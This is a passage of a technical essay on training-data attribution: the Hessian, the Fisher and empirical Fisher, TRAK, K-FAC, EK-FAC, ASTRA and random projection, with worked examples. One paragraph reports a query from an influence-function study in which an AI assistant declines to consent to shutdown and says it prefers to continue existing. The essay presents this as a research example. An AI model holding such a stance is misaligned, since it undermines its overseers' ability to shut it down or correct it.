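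Fitting the training data more closely can make scores computed with F̃ larger. With squared error, suppose the errors on all the training examples shrink to a tenth while J stays the same. The loss gradients also shrink to a tenth, and so do scores computed with F. But F̃ shrinks to a hundredth, and the score uses its inverse, so scores computed with F̃ become ten times larger.

The true effects of removing examples should shrink as the model's predictions approach their targets. In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove that for squared error and logistic loss, an example's influence is its error multiplied by the sensitivity of the query's output to that example's target. To first order, removing an example has the same effect as changing its target to the model's prediction, so the effect is zero if the model already predicts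 the target exactly.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that a classifier with finite weights can never meet the condition for the matrices to agree. Each training input has one fixed label, so a correct model would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which softmax reaches only with infinite weights. This argument treats the training set as the whole distribution, so it applies best to large networks that fit every label. If labels are noisy and the model has too little capacity to memorize them, the matrices can still be close, as in the middle row of the table.

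### How far apart the matrices are in practice

Thomas and colleagues measured H, F and F̃ exactly during training. To keep the matrices manageable, they shrank images to 7 × 7 pixels in greyscale. They trained logistic regressions and small networks on three datasets for 750,000 steps. H soon aligned closely with F and F̃. H and F had nearly the same overall size, but F̃ was larger, and F and F̃ could differ considerably even when the training loss was low.

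Their measure of alignment, the cosine between two matrices, depends mostly on the directions with the highest curvature, but the inverse gives most weight to the flat directions, where the agreement is much worse. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the Hessian with the covariance of the gradients in the attention layers of a small transformer. Close to a minimum, this covariance is nearly the same as F̃. The overlap between the two matrices was between 0.75 and 0.90 for the five steepest directions and about 0.1 for directions 180 to 200.

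Zhang and colleagues found that, within a single fully connected layer, the gradient covariance along the 1,000 steepest directions is roughly proportional to a power of the Hessian's curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error but reached about 1.4 for the softmax loss. In the earlier two-parameter model, an exponent of 1.4 would raise the ratio of the two curvatures from 100 to 631. The score of example B, which lies in the flat direction, would rise from 33 times to about 210 times the score of example A.

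### The case against the empirical Fisher

F̃ is formally a GGN, and people have defended it on that basis. Kunstner and colleagues agree that it is one but show that this guarantees very little. If we treat the probability of the observed label, p, as the network's output, the loss is −log p. Its second derivative with respect to p is 1/p², the square of its first derivative. The GGN for this choice of output is therefore the average of ∇p∇pᵀ/p², which is F̃.

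So F̃ would be the Hessian if the network's probabilities were linear in its parameters. The errors approach zero as the fit improves when the outputs are logits, but when the outputs are probabilities the error is −1/p, whose size is never below 1, so a good fit doesn't make the neglected residual small. Kunstner and colleagues propose using the name GGN only for choices of output where the error can reach zero.

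A more common defence is that F̃ approaches F near a minimum. This requires a correct model and enough data relative to the model's capacity, and good accuracy guarantees neither. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two normally distributed classes. When the classes had the same covariance, the model was correct and F̃ was close to F at the minimum. When the covariances differed, the model was incorrect and F̃ had the wrong shape. The incorrect models still classified at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the correct one.

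The other experiments concern training. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by F⁻¹ before taking a step. Martens considers the loss ½θ², with a single observation at zero, for which F is 1 and F̃ is θ². At θ = 0.1, the step with F is 0.1, which reaches the minimum exactly. The step with F̃ is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and it gets larger as θ approaches zero.

Kunstner and colleagues compared the Fisher with the empirical Fisher, F̃, on small linear models, choosing the best step size and damping for each. F̃ worked well on the a1a classification dataset. On a breast cancer classification dataset, its steps mostly had the right direction but the wrong size. On a regression for Boston house prices, some of its steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. F̃ had an advantage in the classification tests because they started with every probability at 0.5, where p(1 − p) and (1 − p)²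 both equal 0.25 and the two matrices coincide.

Errors in scale matter less for attribution than for training, because a constant factor doesn't change the ranking of training examples. Errors in direction matter just as much, because they change which examples rank first.

### The reply

F̃ takes little compute, and many methods that use it work. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018), on networks that learn one task after another, argues that at a good optimum the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, so F and F̃ behave very similarly. It adds that computing F exactly takes several backward passes per input. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), on training algorithms, also reports that F̃ has been effective, but warns that it can differ significantly from F early in training or when the model is poorly calibrated.

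At a good optimum, the difference between F and F̃ is small, but their ratio can be far from 1. When every training label has a probability of 0.99, F and F̃ have weights of 0.0099 and 0.0001. These weights differ by less than 0.01, but the score uses the inverses of the matrices, which differ by a factor of 99. Calibration is a better justification for replacing F with F̃, as the middle row of the table shows, though a network can be calibrated on new data and still give almost every training label a probability near 1.

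Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one label per input from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher F, with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher F̃. The estimate is noisy because it depends on rare draws of unlikely labels. Some software uses the most likely label instead, which reduces the noise but adds bias. With squared error, the most likely value is the prediction itself, so every gradient would be zero.

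An attribution method must compute every training example's gradient at its observed label anyway, so F̃ takes little extra computation. Sampled labels need a second gradient for each example, which at most doubles the gradient computation. That seems a modest increase for a matrix with a better justification.

F̃ is still used, however. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists it beside the GGN as a standard replacement for the Hessian, and *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, supports it. Its success in training is weak evidence that it suits attribution. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that F̃ may help training by reducing steps in directions where the gradient is noisy, but computing an attribution score involves no such steps.

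F̃ can also fail because it uses too few examples. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) built it from 32 examples to study about 600 million parameters of an image-text model. Thirty-two gradients span at most 32 directions, and damping determined the result in nearly all the others. Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse barely changed its direction (the alignment with the original was 0.987), so the scores were close to plain dot products. Sampling labels from the model wouldn't fix this, because one sampled label per example also gives at most 32 directions.

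### One model with three different answers

We can compare all the matrices in a model with one parameter. Let y given x be normal with mean u = e^(θx) and variance 1, and let the training examples (x, y) be (1, 2) and (2, 0.5). Up to a constant, the loss on an example is ½(u − y)².

With v = e^θ, the total loss is ½(v − 2)² + ½(v² − 0.5)², and its derivative with respect to v is 2v³ − 2. This is zero only at v = 1, so the best fit is θ = 0, and the model predicts 1 for both examples. The first and second derivatives of u with respect to θ are xe^(θx) and x²e^(θx), which equal x and x² at θ = 0.

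| At θ = 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, r = u − y | −1 | 0.5 | |
| First derivative of u | 1 | 2 | |
| Second derivative of u | 1 | 4 | |
| Gradient of the loss, r × first derivative | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| GGN, square of the first derivative | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Residual, r × second derivative | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hessian, GGN + residual | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Empirical Fisher, square of the gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

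F is also 5. If the label is sampled from the model, the expected squared error is the variance, 1, so the expected squared gradient is the square of the first derivative. F̃ is smaller mainly because the second example, which has the steeper slope, has a squared error of only 0.25.

Let the query's output be the prediction at x = 1, whose slope at θ = 0 is also 1. Using sums instead of averages cancels the factor 1/n, so each score is minus the example's gradient divided by the total curvature. The first example scores 1/6 with H, 1/5 with F and 1/2 with F̃. The second example's scores are the negatives of these.

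Removing one of two examples is too large a change for a fair test. The true effects are 0.29 and −1.00, and the empirical Fisher's estimates of ±0.5 come closest only because the straight-line extrapolation is so inaccurate here. With 100 copies of each example, the best fit stays the same, but removing one copy is a small change.

| Matrix | Total curvature | Score of one copy of (1, 2) | Score of one copy of (2, 0.5) |
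|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 600 | 0.00167 | −0.00167 |
| Fisher or GGN | 500 | 0.00200 | −0.00200 |
| Empirical Fisher | 200 | 0.00500 | −0.00500 |
| True effect of retraining | | 0.00167 | −0.00168 |

The Hessian is almost exactly right, the Fisher is 20% too large, and the empirical Fisher is three times too large. All three rank the training examples the same way because, with one parameter, the matrix is a single number that scales every score equally.

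With two parameters, using F̃ in place of H can change how training examples are ranked. Suppose a model estimates the means of two uncorrelated measurements by minimizing squared error, and the measurements' variances in the data are 4 and 0.25. H and F are both the identity matrix, while F̃ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Let the query's output be the sum of the two means. Example C is 2 above the mean on the first measurement and at the mean on the second. Example D is at the mean on the first and 0.5 above the mean on the second. With H or F, C's score is four times D's, which matches the true effects. With F̃, C's gradient of 2 is divided by 4 and D's gradient of 0.5 is divided by 0.25, so D's score is four times C's.

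## Influence functions and TRAK compared term by term

TRAK's derivation starts from logistic regression and does not use the network's Hessian, but Park and colleagues note that its single-model score also follows from computing an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) also treats TRAK as a variant of influence functions with added computational tricks, chiefly random projection, averaging over models and thresholding. Both descriptions omit one change to the matrix that can alter which training example ranks first.

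### From one formula to the other

Let φ be the gradient of the margin, and leave projection aside for the moment. If we put the loss gradient, ∇L(i) = −(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ, into the influence function, with the margin as the query's output, we get

−(1/n) · φ(z)ᵀC⁻¹∇L(i) = φ(z)ᵀ(nC)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

The right side is TRAK's score when nC = ΦᵀΦ, the sum of φφᵀ over the training set. Both methods use the same two gradients, so only the matrix differs.

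If we treat the margin as the network's output, the GGN weights each φφᵀ by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, which is p(1 − p). Park and colleagues' remark is therefore exact for a version of the score that keeps these weights (the matrix R) and drops only the leverage denominator. TRAK sets every weight to 1. In regression with squared error, the second derivative is already 1, so Σφφᵀ is both the GGN and the Fisher.

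The equivalence still holds after projection. Suppose the parameters can move from θ̂ only along the k columns of the random matrix P. The gradient with respect to the k step lengths is Pᵀ∇f, which is TRAK's projected gradient. The projected score is therefore an influence score for a model with k parameters, though it may differ greatly from the score for the full network.

Ten coin flips with seven heads illustrate the effect of the missing weights. The model has one parameter, the logit of heads, and its best-fit value is log(7/3) = 0.8473. Without one of the heads it would be log(6/3) = 0.6931, so including that head raised the logit by 0.1542. Every flip has a margin gradient of 1 or −1, so the Fisher total is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and TRAK's total is 10.

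| Method | Effect of one head | Effect of one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 0.1542 | −0.4055 |
| Influence function | 0.3/2.1 = 0.1429 | −0.7/2.1 = −0.3333 |
| Newton formula | 0.1587 | −0.3704 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.3/10 = 0.03 | −0.7/10 = −0.07 |

TRAK's scores are 0.21 times the influence scores. This changes neither the ranking nor the LDS, but it means we can't read a TRAK score as a predicted change in the margin.

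### Three ways to weight a training example

With two classes, the Fisher, the empirical Fisher and TRAK's matrix are all weighted sums of φφᵀ. The Fisher equals the GGN here, so its weight is p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher's weight is (1 − p)², the squared slope of the loss at the observed label.

| Probability of the observed label | Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
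| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Replacing the margin gradients in TRAK's matrix with loss gradients turns it into the empirical Fisher, which is easy to do by accident. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, an attribution method for language models of up to 8 billion parameters, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Like Park and colleagues, they multiply a matrix of projected gradients by its own transpose, and they call the result a Gauss–Newton approximation. But their rows are gradients of the loss, which already contain the factor 1 − p, so for a single prediction the product is Σ(1 − p)²φφᵀ. Sindlinger and colleagues call TrackStar's matrix a pseudo-Hessian, which is a safer name. *LoRIF* also uses the Gauss–Newton name for a damped matrix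 of loss gradients. It lists TRAK among the methods that have such a matrix, although TRAK's matrix has margin gradients and no added damping.

### Two features, three rankings

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and one parameter for each. A hundred training examples have only the first feature, and 99 of them have the label yes. Another hundred have only the second feature, and 50 of them have the label yes. The fitted probability of yes is 0.99 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The query has both features and the label yes, so its margin is the sum of the two parameters. We want to know how much one yes example from each group raises this margin.

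No training example has both features, so all three matrices are diagonal. Each score is then (1 − p) divided by the total weight of the example's group.

| Method | One yes, first group | One yes, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 0.0102 | 0.0202 |
| Fisher | 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 | 0.5/25 = 0.0200 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 | 0.5/25 = 0.0200 |
| TRAK | 0.01/100 = 0.0001 | 0.5/100 = 0.0050 |

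The Fisher and the empirical Fisher agree because the model is calibrated, and both give almost exactly the right scores. With the Fisher, the factor 1 − p cancels, so a yes example scores 1 divided by the number of yes examples in its group, which is 1/99 in the first group and 1/50 in the second. In TRAK's score, 1 − p does not cancel, so a yes example in the second group scores 50 times as high as one in the first, although its effect is only twice as large.

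TRAK ranks the two groups in the same order as refitting here, but it doesn't always. If the first group had only 20 examples, 19 of them yes, refitting would give 0.0541 for one of those 19, well above the 0.0202 in the second group. TRAK would give the same example 0.05/20 = 0.0025, below the second group's 0.0050.

TRAK also gives the surprising example a score much smaller in magnitude. The only "no" in the original first group scores −1 with the Fisher and −0.0099 with TRAK. Without it, the remaining 99 examples would all agree, and refitting would make the best parameter infinite. Neither score estimates that change well, but the Fisher score is at least large.

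Suppose we change the one label that isn't yes, so that all 100 examples in the first group are labeled yes, and stop training when the model gives yes a probability of 0.99. The model is then closer to the state of a large network that has fitted its training labels.

| Method | One yes, first group | One yes, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, stopped at the same time | 0.0103 | 0.0202 |
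| Fisher | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.0200 |
| TRAK | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |

The first row comes from gradient descent on the total loss, with very small steps and both parameters starting at zero. The Fisher and TRAK scores are the same as before, because neither matrix depends on the labels here. The empirical Fisher's total for the first group has dropped from 0.99 to 0.01, as in the earlier case of 100 examples with the same input. The first example's score is now about a hundred times too large, and the example ranks far above the second when it should rank below it.

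Damping can hide this. Adding 1 to each total changes the empirical Fisher's scores to 0.0099 and 0.0192, which are in the right order again and about the right size. The same damping halves the Fisher's score for the first example, to 0.0050, but changes TRAK's scores by only 1%. The effect of a damping value depends on the scale of the matrix, so comparing matrices at one fixed value can favour the wrong one.

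The example supports using the Fisher's weights, but TRAK did better without them on CIFAR-2. One difference is that the example has a hundred training examples per parameter, so the weighted matrix is easy to invert.

### More than two classes

With several classes, TRAK's matrix isn't the Fisher even if we restore its weights. Let φ_y be the gradient of the margin that an example would have if its label were y. The Fisher sums over every label the model could have drawn, so the example contributes

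Σ_y p_y(1 − p_y)² φ_yφ_yᵀ

With TRAK's weights restored, each example contributes only p(1 − p)φφᵀ, where φ is the margin gradient for the observed label. With two classes, this equals the example's Fisher term, because the other label's margin gradient is −φ and (−φ)(−φ)ᵀ = φφᵀ. With three or more classes, the margin gradients for different labels point in different directions, so the two terms generally differ.

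Tong and colleagues write out the margin's gradient for a linear classifier. With respect to the logits, it is the label's indicator vector minus the probabilities, divided by 1 − p, where p is the correct class's probability. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct, the gradient is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1)/0.3 = (1, −0.67, −0.33). The table shows the curvature each matrix gives for changes in the three logits.

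| Change in the logits | Fisher | TRAK with its weight restored |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.093 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| (0, 1, −2) | 0.60 | 0 |

The change in the last row moves probability from the third class to the second and, to first order, leaves the correct class at 0.7. The margin depends only on the correct class's probability, p, so TRAK's matrix has zero curvature in this direction. Compared with the Fisher, the weighted TRAK matrix omits 1 − p times the covariance of the model's predicted distribution over the wrong classes. That term is never negative, so the weighted TRAK matrix never overstates the Fisher's curvature.

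The missing part also does not shrink when the model is correct. It comes from the curvature of the margin as a function of the logits, so it remains even in a linear classifier, where H equals the Fisher information.

An ImageNet photograph contributes up to 999 directions to the Fisher but only one to TRAK's matrix. Photographs with other labels may supply curvature in many of the missing directions, so over a whole training set TRAK's matrix loses less curvature than the count for one photograph suggests. The missing curvature probably matters most for classes with few examples.

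### Loss or margin as the query's output

TRAK attributes the query's margin to training examples, whereas influence functions usually attribute its loss. For a single model and a query with one label, the choice hardly matters. The query's loss gradient is −(1 − p) times its margin gradient, where p is the probability the model assigns to the query's label, so switching from margin to loss multiplies all of that query's scores by the same negative number (−0.1 if p is 0.9). The example that raises the margin most therefore also lowers the loss most.

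In the coin example, with heads as the query, the influence score of a head changes from 0.1429 to −0.0429, and that of a tail changes from −0.3333 to 0.1000. Refitting gives changes in loss of −0.0488 for the head and 0.1054 for the tail.

Averaging over models breaks this equivalence, because each model has its own p for the query. Suppose two models give the query's label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, and compute these scores for two training examples:

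| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin score, first model (p = 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Margin score, second model (p = 0.99) | 1 | 4 |
| Average margin score | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss score, first model | −1 | −0.5 |
| Loss score, second model | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Average loss score | −0.505 | −0.27 |

B helps more than A when we average margins, but less when we average losses. The second model gives its answer a probability close to 1, so the effects of the training examples on its loss contribute almost nothing to the average.

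The same thing happens to the outputs that the LDS uses as its standard. If two training runs on one subset give margins of 0 and 6, and two runs on another subset both give 2.5, the first subset has the higher average margin (3 against 2.5) but also the higher average loss (0.35 against 0.08). With one run per subset, loss and margin always rank the subsets in opposite orders, so the LDS is the same for either output once the scores change sign to match.

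A similar problem arises when someone adds up scores over a test set to find the training examples that matter most overall. If the scores are for the loss, a query at p = 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one at p = 0.99 with margin scores of the same size. This weighting may suit a developer trying to lower the test loss, but it is less useful for finding out where confident predictions came from.

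The main argument for the margin is that it is closer than the loss to a linear function of which examples are in the training set. Suppose a query starts at p = 0.99, a margin of 4.6, and removing a group of training examples lowers the margin to 0. Even if the margin scores predict this fall perfectly, the corresponding loss scores predict a rise of only 4.6 × 0.01 = 0.046, while the loss actually rises by 0.68. Park and colleagues point out that no additive attribution method can predict an output well if the output isn't close to linear in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues had already rejected the simplest output, whether the model's answer is correct, in favour of a slightly different margin, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. For the three-class example this is log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25, compared with 0.85 for TRAK's margin.

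For a language model, one text contains many predictions, and the loss gradient weights each token's margin gradient by that token's own 1 − p. TRAK instead sums the margin gradients and multiplies the sum by 1 minus the average probability. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.1, the correct factors are 0.01 and 0.9, but TRAK gives both tokens 0.455, so the easy token counts about 45 times too much. For a query of several tokens, switching between the loss and the summed margin can therefore change how the training examples rank, even with a single model.

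Chang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model by searching 19.6 million encyclopedia sentences for those that state a given fact. They scored each search as 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, fell from 0.122 to 0.001 when they applied the factor once per text instead of once per token.

When they applied the factor token by token and scaled every gradient to the same length, the choice of output made little difference. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with the margin and 0.288 with the target token's logit. The loss and the margin should give similar results, because (1 − p)∇f is the loss gradient up to sign. But the test measures whether a method finds sentences that state the fact, not whether it finds the sentences that changed the model.

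### The remaining differences

Influence functions usually add damping, while TRAK relies on projecting gradients to a small number of dimensions, k. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two are not interchangeable. Without damping, projection preserves the scores exactly if it keeps all the directions with non-zero curvature distinct, which requires k to be at least the rank of the curvature matrix. With a smaller k, no bound on the relative error can hold for every pair of gradients. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples, n. Park and colleagues used k = 4,000 in some of their CIFAR-10 tests, where n is 50,000, so TRAK's scores in those tests are not guaranteed to be close to the unprojected ones.

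With damping λ, the required k depends on the effective dimension, the sum of c/(c + λ) over the curvatures c. In the earlier model with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a damping of 1 gives an effective dimension of 0.91 + 0.09 = 1, half the rank. When most curvatures are far below λ, the effective dimension can be a tiny fraction of the rank. Hu and colleagues' bound then controls the error in the damped score, which may differ a good deal from the undamped score.

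TRAK's final score also differs from a pure influence function because TRAK averages 1 − p and the rest of the score separately across models, then multiplies the two averages. Suppose that for one training example, 1 − p is 0.1 under one model and 0.5 under another, and the rest of the score is 1 and 3, respectively. Averaging the complete scores gives 0.8, while TRAK multiplies 0.3 by 2 and gets 0.6. Tong and colleagues show that the gap is always the covariance between the two factors across models.

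The table shows the usual form of each method. Many implementations mix the two. TrackStar, for example, combines TRAK's projection with loss gradients.

| Term | Influence functions | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Usually the query's loss | The query's margin |
| Gradient of the training example | ∇L | −(1 − p)∇f, which equals ∇L for a single label |
| Matrix | The Hessian, or the GGN or Fisher in its place | Σφφᵀ, the margin GGN with every weight set to 1 |
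| Damping | λI added before inverting | None added; a small k has a similar effect |
| Projection | None in the original method | Random, to k dimensions |
| Number of models | Usually one | Up to 100, each trained on a random subset |
| Post-processing | Usually none | Soft-thresholding |

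## Inverting the matrix in large models

A model with one billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would fill a million four-terabyte drives. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) says that inverting a p × p matrix takes about p³ operations, which is 10²⁷ here. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take over 30 years.

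LiSSA never builds the matrix, but it must be rerun for every query and may need thousands of steps each time. To get an inverse that can be reused for all queries, one can either assume that the matrix has a simple structure or reduce the gradients' dimension by random projection before building the matrix.

### K-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 as an approximation of the Fisher for training networks faster. It sets every entry that links two layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. This can change the curvature a lot. In the earlier network with one weight in each of two layers, dropping the mixed entry changes the GGN's curvature from 2 to 1 when both weights move together, and from 0 to 1 when they move in opposite directions.

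K-FAC then simplifies each block. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector a of M inputs by a weight matrix to get P outputs. Let g be the gradient, with respect to those outputs, of the log-likelihood of a label drawn from the model.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is the matrix gaᵀ. Written as one long vector, it is a ⊗ g. The Kronecker product, ⊗, replaces each entry of a with that entry times the whole of g.
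2. The layer's block of F is the average of this vector's outer product with itself, which equals the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ.
3. K-FAC treats a and g as independent, so the average of the product becomes the product of the averages, A ⊗ S. Here A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ.
4. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To multiply a query's gradient by it, we arrange the gradient as a P × M matrix V and compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

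One kind of layer in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or about 2.4 million weights. Its full block would take 22 terabytes to store. A and S together take 40 megabytes, and inverting them takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 10¹⁹ for the full block.

### EK-FAC

The independence assumption in step 3 can give badly wrong curvatures. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and there are two training examples. The first has inputs (2, 0) and a confident prediction, so the average of g² over the model's labels is only 0.01. The second has inputs (0, 1) and an uncertain prediction, so the average is 0.25.

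| Curvature | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 × 0.01/2 = 0.02 | 1 × 0.25/2 = 0.125 |
| K-FAC | 2 × 0.13 = 0.26 | 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065 |

K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average of g², which is 0.13, so it does not account for the model being confident exactly when the first input is large. As a result, it overestimates the first weight's curvature by a factor of 13 and ranks the two weights in the wrong order.

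EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this by measuring the curvatures directly. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are a set of perpendicular directions that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces its eigenvalues:

1. Compute A and S for each layer, as in K-FAC, and find their eigenvectors. The Kronecker products of these are the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S.
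2. Go through the data again with labels drawn from the model. Express each gradient in terms of these eigenvectors and average the square of each component. The averages are the new eigenvalues.
3. For each query, express its gradient in the same way, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping λ, and convert back.

In the small example, each eigenvector corresponds to one of the two weights, so EK-FAC recovers 0.02 and 0.125 exactly. In general, the true block also has off-diagonal entries when written in the basis of K-FAC's eigenvectors, and EK-FAC leaves those out.

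The correction takes extra memory. A layer with MP weights needs M² + P² + MP stored numbers, which for the GPT-2 layer is 5.25 times the number of weights.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million parameters. The paper covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

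Later papers differ on which matrix this was. Hu and colleagues cite it as an example of the empirical Fisher, but the original text states that the labels are sampled from the model's own output distribution and warns against using the training labels. The matrix therefore approximates F, which equals the GGN for these models. At each position, the model still reads the true preceding tokens from real text, and only the token to be predicted is sampled.

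In a language model, a text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the curvature depends on how correlated those gradients are. If the gradients of T tokens are independent and average to zero, the curvature is T times that of one token. If they are identical, it is T² times that of one token, which for the 512-token sequences used here is 512 times larger than in the independent case. Real text lies somewhere in between, probably at different points for different directions, since the gradients for a text's topic may be similar at every token while those for grammar may not. The researchers computed A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with the full summed gradients, so the eigenvalues account for the correlations even though A and S do not.

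"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checks its scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than retraining. On small datasets and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than plain gradient dot products. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

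In one query, an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, one of the top training passages is about Israeli coalition politics and includes the statement that a government has no right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage is from a novel in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to its computer, Hal. The larger model's top passages share the query's theme but little of its wording.

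Because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers separately, each score is a sum of one term per layer. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the network, though the middle layers accounted for more of the abstract connections and the top and bottom layers for more of the overlap in wording.

After EK-FAC, most of the remaining computation went into the training gradients. Computing them for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining, and searching separately for each query would mean repeating that work every time. One solution was to consider only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this would miss passages like the one about Hal. The other was to keep compressed gradients for hundreds of queries in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them at once. The researchers used this method to search at least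 10 million sequences, which was still only a fraction of the training data.

### Refining the answer with ASTRA

EK-FAC's approximation does not improve with more computation. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that its error is still much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the true eigenvectors, which are one of the main things it can get wrong.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two methods in an algorithm called ASTRA. To find (G + λI)⁻¹v, where G is the GGN and v is the query's gradient, ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeats

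t ← t − α(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹((G + λI)t − v)

where Ĝ is the EK-FAC matrix. The expression in the right-hand brackets is the remaining error in the equation, computed with the real G on small batches of data. LiSSA would subtract a multiple of this error directly. ASTRA first multiplies it by EK-FAC's inverse, which lengthens the steps in flat directions, where LiSSA is slow.

In the earlier model, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, no damping and v = (1, 1), the correct answer is (0.1, 10). If EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 8 and 0.2, its answer is (0.125, 5), which is half the correct value in the flat direction. With α = 1, each ASTRA step halves the error in that direction, so six steps bring the answer within 1% of the correct value, compared with 919 steps for LiSSA.

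Real runs need more steps because the batches are noisy. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and the experiments used 200 for most models and 300 for GPT-2. Every query needs these steps in addition to EK-FAC, but if the search covers a large training set, computing the training gradients still takes most of the time.

ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all settings tested. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, an image network, on a subset of CIFAR-10. The LDS there was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several models. For convolutional layers like those in ResNet-9, K-FAC needs two further assumptions, one of which is that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. On clothing images, much of the gain appeared only after averaging over models, which suggests that randomness in training was the larger problem there. The training sets were small,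 at most 6,144 examples, because each LDS required retraining the model 1,000 to 10,000 times.

### Why preserving dot products isn't enough

Random projection makes it practical to store the training gradients instead of recomputing them. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which about log(n)/ε² random dimensions are enough to preserve all the distances between n vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε, however many dimensions the vectors started with. The projection also approximately preserves dot products, with errors that are small compared with the product of the vectors' norms. Hu and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee accurate attribution scores, because projection also changes the matrix that we invert.

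In the two-parameter model, the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting the gradients onto the single direction (1, 1)/√2 leaves their dot products with the query at exactly 3 and 1. But the curvature along that direction is the average of 10 and 0.1, or 5.05, and both dot products are now divided by it.

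| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, before and after projection | 3 | 1 |
| Score before projection | 0.30 | 10 |
| Score after projection | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Score before projection, with λ = 10 | 0.15 | 0.099 |
| Score after projection, with λ = 10 | 0.20 | 0.066 |

Without damping, B's score falls to a fiftieth of its correct value, below A's. With heavy damping, the projected scores differ from the unprojected ones by at most about a third and rank in the same order.

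As described earlier, without damping, the number of projected dimensions, k, must be at least the rank of the matrix. Hu and colleagues prove this by showing that if k is smaller, projection sends some direction with non-zero curvature to zero. A gradient in that direction has a positive score with itself before projection and a score of zero afterwards.

### The effective dimension

With damping λ, the effective dimension d replaces the rank. It is the sum of c/(c + λ) over the curvatures c, so a direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to d, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost nothing. In these low-curvature directions, the damped inverse is close to 1/λ whatever the curvature is, so projection can distort the curvature there without much harm.

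Suppose a matrix has five curvatures: 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The table gives each direction's contribution.

| λ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
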